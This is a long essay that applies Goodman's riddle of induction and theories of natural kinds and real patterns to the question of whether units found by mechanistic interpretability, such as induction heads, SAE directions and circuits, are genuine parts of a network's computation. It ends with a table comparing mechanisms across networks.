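# Projectibility as a test for genuine units of computation in neural networks

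## Goodman's riddle, natural kinds and the parts of a neural network

In the philosophy of science, a category or claim is projectible when the cases people have examined justify conclusions about cases they have not. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who made the idea famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), illustrated it with two examples. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, there is reason to expect that the next piece will too. But there is no reason to expect the next man in a room to be a third son because one man there is, even though both observations are instances of generalisations.

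The same distinction matters inside artificial neural networks. Developers design a network's training procedure, which produces a computation that nobody designed. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation from the inside, and researchers have reported many parts, or *units*, that seem to do identifiable jobs. When does a unit picked out by researchers count as part of the network's own computation? The researchers chose the examples, the measuring technique and the label, and any of these choices might make a part appear where the network has none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as how best to carve a network "at its joints", the traditional metaphor for dividing nature into its real kinds.

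The projectibility test comes from Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Researchers find a unit on one set of cases (the *source*), make a claim about it, and check whether the claim holds on cases they didn't use to find the unit (the *target*), such as new inputs, unfamiliar data, retrained versions of the network, or other networks. It takes a separate argument to show why success on the target is evidence that the unit is real and not merely useful.

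### Green and grue

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. According to Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman accepted that no such justification could be found. His "new riddle" was why people treat some generalisations as legitimate conjectures but dismiss others supported by exactly the same evidence.

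Suppose we call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before 1 January 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If gemmologists have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, then all thousand are also grue. Each observation is therefore an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". An emerald first dug up in 2051 should be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second. Examining more emeralds before 2050 cannot separate the two, because each new green emerald is an instance of both. Waiting until 2051 would let us rule out this version of grue, but not a version with a later date, such as 2060.

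An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue, though Goodman found that readers often thought it did. If all emeralds are grue, those already examined stay green, and those not examined before 2050 were blue all along.

Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts from. Goodman used this point to answer most people's first objection to "grue", which is that its definition mentions a date and "green" does not. He defined a companion word, *bleen*, which applies to a thing if it is examined before 2050 and is blue, or if it is not examined before 2050 and is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before 2050 and grue, or not examined before 2050 and bleen". For that speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The objection therefore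 assumes the preference for starting from "green" that it was supposed to defend.

An appeal to simplicity runs into similar trouble, because any theory, however contrived, can be written as a single hypothesis. Scorzato shows this by bundling all of a theory's hypotheses into one symbol Ξ, so that the whole theory becomes Ξ = 0. Scorzato proposes counting assumptions only in formulations whose basic quantities are directly measurable. The bundled theory is logically equivalent to the original, but nobody can in general measure Ξ directly and report a central value with an error bar. This is one of many proposals, and Scorzato reports that no solution is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book.

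### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer depends on how people have used the predicates in the past. People have repeatedly projected "green", meaning that they took a generalisation that had held for the cases they had seen and applied it to cases they had not. Nobody has done this with "grue". A predicate gains what Goodman called *entrenchment* from being successfully projected in the past. When two generalisations fit the evidence so far but conflict about future cases, the one with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

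Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, not to the word itself. *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* quotes Goodman as saying that a predicate shares in the projections of "all predicates coextensive with it", meaning those true of the same things. The French word *vert* therefore shares the record of past projections of "green". Goodman also let a newly coined predicate inherit some entrenchment from an established family to which its class belongs. Without that provision, the account would not work for a young science, whose terms are all new. Even with it, the help is limited, since a predicate such as "induction head" has been in use for only a few years, compared with millennia for "green".

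A deeper complaint is that Goodman's rule would have given a community that had always spoken of grue things just as good a reason to go on doing so. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls Goodman's conclusion somewhat pessimistic because, for all anyone knows, the entrenchment of "green" might be an accident of history. Goodman suggested that entrenchment could help to tell genuine kinds from artificial ones, but *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* finds little more than hints of how entrenchment and genuine kinds are connected.

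### Quine on kinds

In "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine (1969) tried to explain projectibility in terms of kinds. His intuitive reason for expecting the next emerald to be green is that two green emeralds are more similar to each other than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. Green emeralds form a kind, and for Quine a predicate is projectible when the things it applies to are exactly the members of some kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it matches divisions that exist in nature itself, whatever people happen to care about or do.

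Applying a logical operation such as negation to a kind does not always produce another kind. "Raven" is projectible, but "non-raven", which covers shoes, galaxies and prime numbers, is not. Quine allows some exceptions, such as "male human" and "non-male human", which are both projectible because non-male humans are the remainder of a group that was already a kind. Similarly, if a set of components in a neural network is a genuine unit, the remaining components need not form another one.

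Quine considered similarity a shaky foundation, and wrote of the "dubious scientific standing" of the general notion. In the essay he gives an account of where the human sense of similarity comes from and how it improves. He traces it first to natural selection, since creatures that grouped things in ways that led to false expectations tended to leave fewer descendants. This gives people a weak reason to trust their groupings. Quine's own cautionary example is colour, which he says is king in our innate sense of quality but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". *Simple Colours* (2009) takes this remark as its starting point.

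Science later revises our untutored standards of similarity. Zoologists, for example, consider a marsupial mouse more like a kangaroo than like an ordinary mouse, though an untrained observer would say the opposite. Quine measures this scientific kind of similarity by how far one thing could replace another in "the cosmic machine revealed by science" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution quotes Quine on evolving similarity*). On this view, a mature science no longer needs a general notion of similarity, because its theories specify which similarities matter.

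The first of these stages is missing for neural networks, because evolution gave people no sense of which patterns of numbers in a network are alike. The evidence suggests that human instinct is a bad guide there. Buckner's case is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. In the best-known one, a change too small for people to see led an image classifier to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers attributed such errors to noise that the network had memorised, but Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose experiments Buckner describes, found that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. When they filtered the training images to remove patterns that people cannot recognise, networks trained on the filtered images were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The classifiers had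 been using patterns that no human would have thought to group together, and these patterns projected to new images.

Quine gave a practical reason for trusting the predicates that come naturally to people but, as Buckner points out, he never showed that other predicates fail. So if a proposed unit makes sense to a human reader, that is weaker evidence that the unit is genuine than one might hope, and if it looks bizarre, that is not strong evidence against it. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. For studying networks, only the second half of Quine's account remains, in which a way of sorting things earns trust through the predictions it supports.

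### What there is to sort

Most of this research concerns *transformers*, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token. The numbers that a network computes on a given input are its *activations*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running lists as a shared channel, the *residual stream*, to which each component adds its output. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer does two things:

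h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens using several *attention heads* in parallel. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its *neurons*. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final list is the sum of the initial list and all the components' outputs, so we can ask what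 any single component contributed.

Neurons and attention heads are mostly not the natural units of neural networks, although they are easy to identify and researchers hoped for some years that they would be. A single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, a condition known as *polysemanticity*, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no better as units.

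Researchers have therefore turned to *directions*. A direction is a fixed weighting of all the numbers in an activation, and its strength on a given input is the weighted sum. For an activation of just two numbers, (3, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A *feature* is a property that the network is said to represent, and researchers usually identify it with a direction. Barez and colleagues require more than correlation. A feature's activation must predict the concept in question and also be causally relevant to it. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a chatbot towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may not be the only way the network represents refusal, or the whole of that representation.

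One hypothesis for why directions do better than neurons is *superposition*, in which networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, so each neuron seems to respond to a jumble of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to find a unit. One starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. For example, given sentences labelled as past or present tense, a probe learns a weighting of the activations that tells the two apart. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

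The other route starts from the network and asks afterwards what the parts do. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is its strength on the current input, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. A dictionary may hold many thousands of directions, or millions. To label a direction, a researcher typically reads the passages where it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or play no causal role.

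Units also combine into *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers take to carry out some task. In practice, researchers define the task with a set of prompts that exercise it, and judge the circuit by how well it recovers the full network's performance on those prompts. The behaviour that a circuit explains, its *phenomenon*, is therefore only as broad as that set of prompts.

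### Interventions and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a part matters by changing it and watching the output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with something neutral, such as its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation from another. Suppose a network completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If copying one head's activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Paris", that head was carrying information about the location. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour, for instance to make refusals more or less likely.

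Ablation also yields the standard score for a circuit, its *faithfulness*:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, G is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component that could belong to a circuit has been ablated. The letter m stands for a measure of performance on the task, averaged over the prompts, so that m(C) is the performance left when everything outside the circuit has been ablated. A common choice for m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Say the full network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then

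f(C) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. The score can go above 1. If some of the components outside the circuit were working against the right answer, ablating them might lift m(C) to 4.7, for a faithfulness of 1.2. The entire network scores exactly 1 by definition, so a high score is interesting only when the circuit is small. And all three values of m come from one set of prompts and one way of ablating. A faithfulness of 0.8 describes the source, and using it to predict what the circuit will do on other prompts is a projection.

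### The induction head

The *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues brought to prominence in 2022, is the field's best candidate for a "green emerald". It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a story has introduced a character called Zorvik Pell and the text has just reached "Zorvik" again, an induction head raises the score of "Pell", even though the name did not appear in the training data.

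In the usual account the job takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer, a *previous-token head*, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Pell" now carries the information that "Zorvik" came before.
2. When "Zorvik" comes round again, the induction head, in a later layer, gives most of its weight to positions whose record matches the current token. That picks out "Pell".
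3. The induction head copies the token at that position into the stream at the current one, which raises the logit of "Pell" as the next token.

Researchers commonly look for such heads by giving the network a random string of tokens twice in a row. Patterns in ordinary language don't help predict a random string, so if the predictions become accurate the second time, something in the network must be copying from the first.

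Goodman's riddle applies closely to attention heads. Suppose that a head has behaved like an induction head on each of a thousand passages. These observations equally support the claim that it performs induction and the claim that it performs induction on the passages examined so far but does some other job on the rest. The rival hypothesis is contrived in Goodman's emerald example, but it is a real possibility here because polysemantic heads do different jobs on different inputs. Testing the head on computer code or Finnish would rule out rival hypotheses that it behaves differently on those inputs. Endless others would still fit every test anyone has run. How seriously to take them depends on whether "induction head" picks out a kind, as "green" seems to, or only the cases that researchers happened to look at.

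## Why success on new cases might show that a unit is real

Suppose that researchers identify an induction head on one set of passages, and that it goes on to behave as they predicted on a thousand others. They can use the head for prediction whatever explains this success. To conclude that it is also a genuine part of the network's computation, they need an inference to the best explanation, an argument that the head's being real would account for the success better than anything else. It has four premises:

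1. Claims about the unit, which researchers found on the source, also hold on a target that they did not use to find it.
2. The success was not luck, and nothing in the way researchers chose or measured the target guaranteed it.
3. The best explanation of such success is that something in the network keeps together the properties by which researchers recognise the unit.
4. Whatever the network keeps together in this way is a real unit of its computation.

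So the unit is probably real.

If the argument works, it supports the *sufficiency thesis* that a unit is real if claims about it project. Researchers who discard a unit because claims about it failed on new cases rely on the *necessity thesis* that a unit is real only if claims about it project. Either thesis could be true while the other is false.

### Tolerance and luck

Premise 1 depends on a choice of tolerance as well as on results. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any series of numbers equals any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. The readings 5, 7, 6 are the pattern 1, 2, 3 plus 4, 5, 3. They are also the pattern 9, 9, 9 plus −4, −2, −3. So a pattern can always be found in new data, though the remainder, or noise, may be larger than before. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 on the source and 0.6 on the target, whether it has projected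 depends on how large a drop we choose to tolerate.

Premise 2 is included because true generalisations can be accidents. Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2014) borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a roulette wheel comes up red a hundred times in a row and someone has watched the first fifty spins. That all hundred spins are red explains why the first fifty were, but a spectator who knows the wheel is fair has no reason to bet on red at the fifty-first. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they screen many candidates. If a network has 1,024 irrelevant attention heads, and each has an independent one-half chance of passing each of ten new prompts, then on average one will pass all ten, since 1,024 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1.

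### Clusters and mechanisms

Richard Boyd gives the classic defence of premise 3 in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991). He starts from John Locke's view that nature makes things alike or different but that people alone sort them into kinds, which Boyd thinks would leave induction without any basis. Suppose every sample of a substance dissolves in acid because of its microscopic structure. Chemists can expect the next sample to dissolve only if they have reason to think it shares that structure, and an arbitrary definition of the substance gives them no such reason. Categories must therefore follow the causal structure of the world to be fit for induction. Conversely, Hilary Kornblith, whom Slater quotes, argues that because scientific inductions have worked remarkably well, the kinds that explain their success must exist.

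Boyd describes such kinds as *homeostatic* (self-stabilising) *property clusters*. Each consists of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause this. Biological species are the standard example. The members of a species resemble one another in many ways, though perhaps no single trait is common to them all, and Boyd attributes the resemblance to interbreeding, shared selection pressures and constraints on development.

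An induction head also has a cluster of properties: its attention pattern, its copying, its dependence on a previous-token head, and the fact that ablating it worsens predictions of repeated text. On Boyd's account, the head is a real unit if a mechanism explains why these properties go together. Possible mechanisms include the weights that connect the two heads and the pressure of training, which rewards good predictions of repeated text. A collection of heads that share only high scores on one researcher's prompts would not qualify.

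Slater argues that homeostatic mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for successful induction. They are not sufficient because a mechanism can itself be unreliable. Slater imagines a guest room whose thermostat sometimes cuts out. Guests cannot infer from the thermostat's presence that the room will stay warm, and adding a robot to switch it back on would not solve the problem, because the robot might also be unreliable. Carl Craver, whom Slater also discusses, raises a regress problem. If one kind of mechanism unites each kind of thing, we must then explain what unites those mechanisms into a kind.

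Such mechanisms are not necessary either, since properties can stay together because nothing disturbs them. Two species of fruit fly that do not interbreed may remain alike because they inherited the same traits, which Slater compares to what Francis Crick called "frozen accidents". A network that has finished training is close to being a frozen accident. No process inside it preserves an induction head, which persists because nobody changes the weights.

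Slater therefore keeps the cluster and drops the mechanism. In a *stable property cluster*, some of the properties are a reliable sign of the rest. Slater compares them to a clique of five friends: anyone who spots three of them at the shopping centre can bet that the other two are nearby. In simplified form, a cluster K is stable when, for many smaller groups S of its properties,

P(x has most of K | x has S) is high,

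and would stay high under any change of circumstances that matters to the inquiry. Individual things need not keep the properties for long. This suits attention heads, which often do several jobs. A head can belong to the cluster on the inputs where it performs induction, provided that on those inputs the attention pattern is a good sign of the copying and of the effect of ablation.

Which changes matter depends on the inquiry, and Slater accepts that a cluster may be a natural kind for one science and not for another. A different head might have learned the job if training had begun from different random numbers. Engineers who monitor a single released model can ignore that possibility, but it is central to any claim about transformers in general. Slater denies that this dependence on the inquiry lets people create kinds just by defining them. Even after they have settled what they want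 to know, they can be wrong about whether the properties cluster.

Even this account may be too narrow, because some properties support predictions only in combination. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, reports an objection from Manolo Martínez, who imagines three of the friends in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them reveals nothing about the others, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third is absent. Similarly, if a network represented a word's meaning by whether exactly one of two neurons was active, neither neuron alone might predict anything, but the pair could still be a good unit.

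### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses a dispute over whether beliefs exist if individual beliefs don't correspond to individual pieces of brain tissue. It starts with a simpler case, a rectangle of 900 dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make a row of black bars, and random noise then changes some of the dots. Someone could transmit the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

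The saving depends on the noise. Leaving aside the few bits for the rule itself, the most economical list of exceptions takes about

900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the proportion of dots whose colour the noise has reversed. At 1% the list takes about 73 bits, and at 25% about 730. At 50% it takes the full 900, so the rule saves nothing.

Dennett ties the reality of a pattern to prediction as well as to compression. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a crude pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. If both patterns are real, both men will get rich, and there may be no fact about which pattern is the right one. Similarly, a rough account of a circuit and a detailed one could both describe real patterns in the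 same network.

A real pattern also need not correspond to any single orderly process. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain show the same pattern more clearly. Dennett replies that order can arise from the combined statistical effect of a great many small events. So a direction could be a real unit even if no neuron or head corresponds to it, as long as it shortens the description of the activations and helps predict new ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar view of networks, equating structure with compressibility. A failure to compress can also be informative. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), if the parts of a model have no simpler interpretation, researchers will find no shorter description of them that works.

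It is easy to cheat at compression by giving each picture a name and transmitting "F" in place of 900 dots. Dennett's answer is that the code must cover every possible picture, which requires names 900 bits long. The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders. Rewriting an activation of several thousand numbers as a few dozen strengths saves less than it seems to, because in a dictionary of a million directions it takes about 20 bits to identify the direction each strength belongs to. The dictionary also has to be stored, and it must work on activations it was not trained on.

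James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) thought that Dennett had counted too many patterns as real. In the definition that McAllister quotes, they require a real pattern to be projectible and to encode something in the data more economically than a bit map does. They measure economy by *logical depth*, roughly the amount of computation it takes to unpack a short description. They also require that no physically possible device could make the same projections from another real pattern of lower logical depth. A direction labelled "legal language" would fail this condition if a count of words such as "plaintiff" and "appellant" predicted everything the direction predicts with less computation.

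Premise 4 is still open to the objection that "real" is just a compliment for useful patterns. Wallace (2024) defends Dennett's idea in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* but also raises this objection, arguing that scientists who use a pattern do nothing differently if they call it real. He looks for the answer in the mathematics that relates one level of description to another. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid flow from the behaviour of atoms, so the fluid is more than a convenient fiction. The equivalent for neural networks would be to derive from the weights that a head will copy tokens. This is possible in principle because all the weights can be inspected, and it would support premise 3 in a way that success on further inputs cannot.

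### Success without a unit

Valero defends the strongest form of the sufficiency thesis, which says that being natural is the same thing as being projectible, and that both come in degrees. A category can be highly projectible by supporting generalisations with few exceptions (*robustness*) or by supporting many different generalisations (*variety*). "Tiger" supports predictions about diet, anatomy and ancestry, whereas "discovered on a Tuesday" supports almost none.

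P. D. Magnus has objected that the projectibility test is too permissive. Jade is two different minerals, but both are hard and make good tools, so claims about jade project to new samples. Valero replies that jade is natural to some degree, and that drawing a sharp line between natural and unnatural kinds was a mistake. Networks might contain similar cases. For example, a direction labelled "negative sentiment" might combine one mechanism that responds to insults with another that responds to sad news. The claim that this direction lowers a film review's predicted rating could project very well, but a claim about which earlier components feed it might hold only for whichever mechanism the researcher happened to study.

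*Artefacts*, which are products of the observer's equipment or methods, are a more serious problem for premise 3. Buckner stresses that they can be predictive. A lens flare shows where the light source was in each new photograph, though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner used to get migraine auras when cycling through a certain German forest on sunny days, and at no other time during that stay. The aura predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When a signal with a sudden jump is approximated by a sum of finitely many smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. The overshoot accurately marks the jump's position but gives the wrong value for the signal.

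Buckner worries that classifiers produce artefacts of this sort and that scientists will mistake them for features of the world. But if an early layer distorts the image and later layers use the distortion, someone studying the classifier itself can count the distortion as a genuine part of the computation, even though it is misleading about the image. Interpretability researchers have more reason to worry about artefacts from their own tools. For example, the limits of a sparse autoencoder's approximation could produce a direction that appears reliably on every new batch of text.

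Buckner suggests three ways to catch artefacts. Researchers can trace their causes, as when they found that a setting in image-generating networks produced checkerboard patterns. They can triangulate by studying the same question with several methods, though this works only if the methods don't share the fault. They can also intervene, and medicine that prevented the aura would not change the forest. Buckner allows that requiring successful intervention may be too strong for some sciences, but networks are easy to intervene on, so the requirement is reasonable here. It narrows the sufficiency thesis, because a correlation that extends to new inputs is not enough unless an interventional claim extends to them too.

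Success may also come from regularities in the data. A probe for past tense might work on new newspaper articles because old and new articles alike contain "yesterday" and verbs ending in "-ed", which is a fact about English and not about how the network handles tense. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) describes training as a search for real patterns in the data, in Dennett's sense. In a related dispute among linguists, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends the reality of linguistic structure in both minds and networks, and reports that Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman question whether the patterns are in the head or in the language. It holds that linguistic theory can be real without matching any built-in circuit. If so, linguistic theory could predict a network's behaviour very well without identifying a unit in it.

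Regularities in the data are a reason to expect units, because training rewards a network for exploiting them. But they can also let a probe succeed on new cases when the network has no such unit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the network, or choose text in which the usual regularity fails. If ablating a probe's supposed tense direction doesn't affect the network's choice of verb endings, the probe probably succeeded because of regularities in English.

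McAllister's objection is more sweeping. A final dataset of every observation scientists ever make would contain every pattern with some amount of noise, and the order in which scientists gathered the observations cannot affect which patterns are real. So projectibility measures how widely a claim holds, but it cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones without an arbitrary limit on noise. Compression does no better, because a change in the surrounding causes can hide a real pattern in noise and make a bogus one the shorter description. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

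Valero's appeal to degrees removes the need for an arbitrary limit, though McAllister would still deny that noise has any bearing on reality. A better reply is that the order of observation matters as evidence, even if it does not change what is real, because people can tailor a pattern to data they have already seen but not to new data. Interpretability researchers want to know which descriptions of a network will hold up, over what range, and under what interventions. If every pattern is real, calling a pattern real does not answer that question, but the test still bears on it, even if McAllister is right about the metaphysics.

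### Real units that hardly project

The necessity thesis also faces counterexamples. Quayshawn Spencer cites element 117, now called tennessine. Chemical elements are model natural kinds, but chemists had made only six atoms of this one, each lasting less than a second, so they could draw few general conclusions about it. Valero replies that Spencer has confused what people can learn about a category with the generalizations it would support. Theoretical models already predict a melting point between 350 and 550 °C, and the element's instability is itself a dependable general fact.

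A network could contain something similar, such as a circuit that responds only to one rare string of characters. There would be few kinds of claims to make about it, but those claims could hold without exception, so the circuit would not refute the necessity thesis if robustness alone is enough. Slater also notes that some clusters of properties are stable only in certain surroundings. For example, the properties that define a type of cell may go together in the body but not in a Petri dish. A unit might likewise be real on ordinary prose but break down on corrupted text. The necessity thesis is therefore plausible only for a stated range of conditions, and failure outside that range does not show that the unit isn't real within it.

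### Human words and alien features

On Goodman's account of entrenchment, a label's past use affects how much confidence a unit deserves before anyone tests it, but that use may have been on other kinds of things. People have successfully applied "true" to statements for thousands of years, but hardly ever to directions in a network's activations. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates true statements about cities from false ones. The direction might track truth, what most people believe, or what a reference book would print, and these coincide for well-known cities. The long record of the word "true" gives no reason to prefer the first reading. The label "induction head" has a much shorter record, but that record at least comes from its use on networks.

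Boyd's theory of reference offers a partial reply. It holds that a term can refer to a kind before anyone knows the correct definition, provided that the kind causally influences how people use the term. "Truth direction" might then be a provisional name for whatever the probe has found. But researchers could not assume that what they have named has the properties the word "truth" ordinarily implies, and they would have to test for each one separately.

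Adversarial examples show the opposite mismatch, in which patterns are predictive but humans cannot recognise them. Buckner thinks that such patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues found, also help to explain why adversarial images transfer between networks. Researchers had expected an adversarial image to fool only the network it was designed for, but such images often fooled other networks too, and even produced the same wrong labels. One would expect this if different networks learn the same predictive patterns from natural images. Buckner adds that several groups published commentaries on the work by Ilyas and colleagues, and that even the groups that were sceptical at first replicated and extended it.

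People can sometimes make at least partial sense of the patterns. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), which Buckner describes, people guessed which labels a machine would give to apparently meaningless images, and they did much better than chance for most of the images. But people would not have picked out these patterns on their own, so a pattern can be projectible without being natural to humans.

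Buckner accepts that some such features may be artefacts. Gabriel Goh has proposed dividing such features into two types. *Ensembles* combine many weak, fragile signals into one useful and robust feature. *Containments* mix a useful, robust feature with a useless one, so a cleaner feature could always replace them. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep ensembles but would have little reason to keep containments.

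That advice is for scientists who want to describe the world, but someone describing the classifier has to keep a containment if the classifier's output depends on it, even though a better feature was available. Researchers who keep only the directions they can name therefore risk discarding parts of the computation that would pass every test on new cases.

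## Stating the claim to be tested

To run the test, researchers first write down which claim about a unit they want to project, from which source and to which target. "This is an induction head" is too vague to test. It could mean that the head copies text, that it belongs to a particular circuit, or that the network would copy less well without it. Showing one of these on random strings in a small network does not establish the other two, or that any of the three is true in a chatbot.

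### Three claims about one head

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) classifies five of them as induction heads based on their behavior. Below, H refers to one of these five.

A *structural claim* is about which components make up a unit, where they lie and how they connect. One example is that H gets its record of preceding tokens from L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), a previous-token head. The evidence for this comes from the weights. Each head writes to the residual stream in some directions and reads from it in others, and one head can pass information directly to another only if these directions overlap. Wang measures the overlap with a *coupling coefficient*:

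C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, R is the matrix through which the later head reads, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the two heads had random orientations, C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. L4H11 has the highest score with all five induction heads on the channel that a previous-token head would use. This shows that a channel exists, but to show that H uses it, researchers would also have to patch what passes along it and see H's attention change.

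A *functional claim* is about what a unit computes, regardless of which components compute it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads this way, by two behaviours on repeated random sequences. The head attends to the token to be copied (*prefix matching*) and raises that token's logit (*copying*). A head could attend to the right token and then lower its logit, so the evidence has to show both behaviours on the range of inputs that the claim covers.

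An *interventional claim* is about what happens to the output when someone changes the unit. For H, the claim might be that the network gets worse at predicting repeated text if researchers freeze H's output at its average value. Wang tests claims like this with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measures the *induction gain*:

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the copy

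The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next token. If the loss is 10 on the first block and 2 on the copy, the gain is 8, and an ablation that reduces the gain to 4 halves it. This result needs a comparison with ablating random heads from the same layers, since damage to any part of a network might make it predict worse.

### How the claims come apart

Wang's results show that the functional claim can hold when a strong interventional claim fails. Freezing all five induction heads destroyed only 60.8% of the gain. Wang also used the coupling coefficients to sort the heads into communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five. Freezing that community destroyed 94.7% of the gain, compared with 1.9% for random sets of the same size. So the five heads do copy, but the network can still copy without them. The other 25 heads have little effect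 individually, but together they account for much of the remaining gain.

The reverse can also happen. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, even though the cable doesn't play it. When Wang deleted two specific dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, 92.3% of the induction gain disappeared, while deleting two random dimensions removed 0.2%. The interventional claim therefore holds very well. But deleting the two specific dimensions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, so they must carry something that the network needs for more than copying.

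A structural claim about the weights cannot fail on new prompts, because the weights don't change with the prompt. H has its channel from L4H11 even on text where it does an entirely different job. A serious test of the claim therefore needs a different network or a fine-tuned one.

Researchers often use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models, and they checked that their scores agreed with weight-based measures in small models without MLPs. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) states in a footnote that a true induction head "must be verified mechanistically", but selects heads by their prefix-matching scores. This may be reasonable, but anyone who infers the two-head circuit from a high score in a large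 model is already projecting from small networks to large ones.

### Claims about two networks

If the target is another network, researchers must first decide what would count as a counterpart of H there. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a team that finds two "noun phrase heads", which attach adjectives to their nouns, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in a small model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and a retrained model might well use different heads, so the claim as reported cannot project, though some broader claim might.

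Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different networks may correspond. The table gives a sample claim for each and matches these samples to the three kinds of claim about H.

| Respect | Sample claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both networks have heads that copy the token that followed | Functional |
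| Positional | In both, these heads lie about halfway through the layers | Structural |
| Relational | In both, these heads read from a previous-token head in an earlier layer | Structural |
| Configurational | In both, the weights of these heads lie in the same region of the space of possible weights | Structural |
| Developmental | In both, these heads appear after about two billion tokens of training | Functional, tested repeatedly during training |

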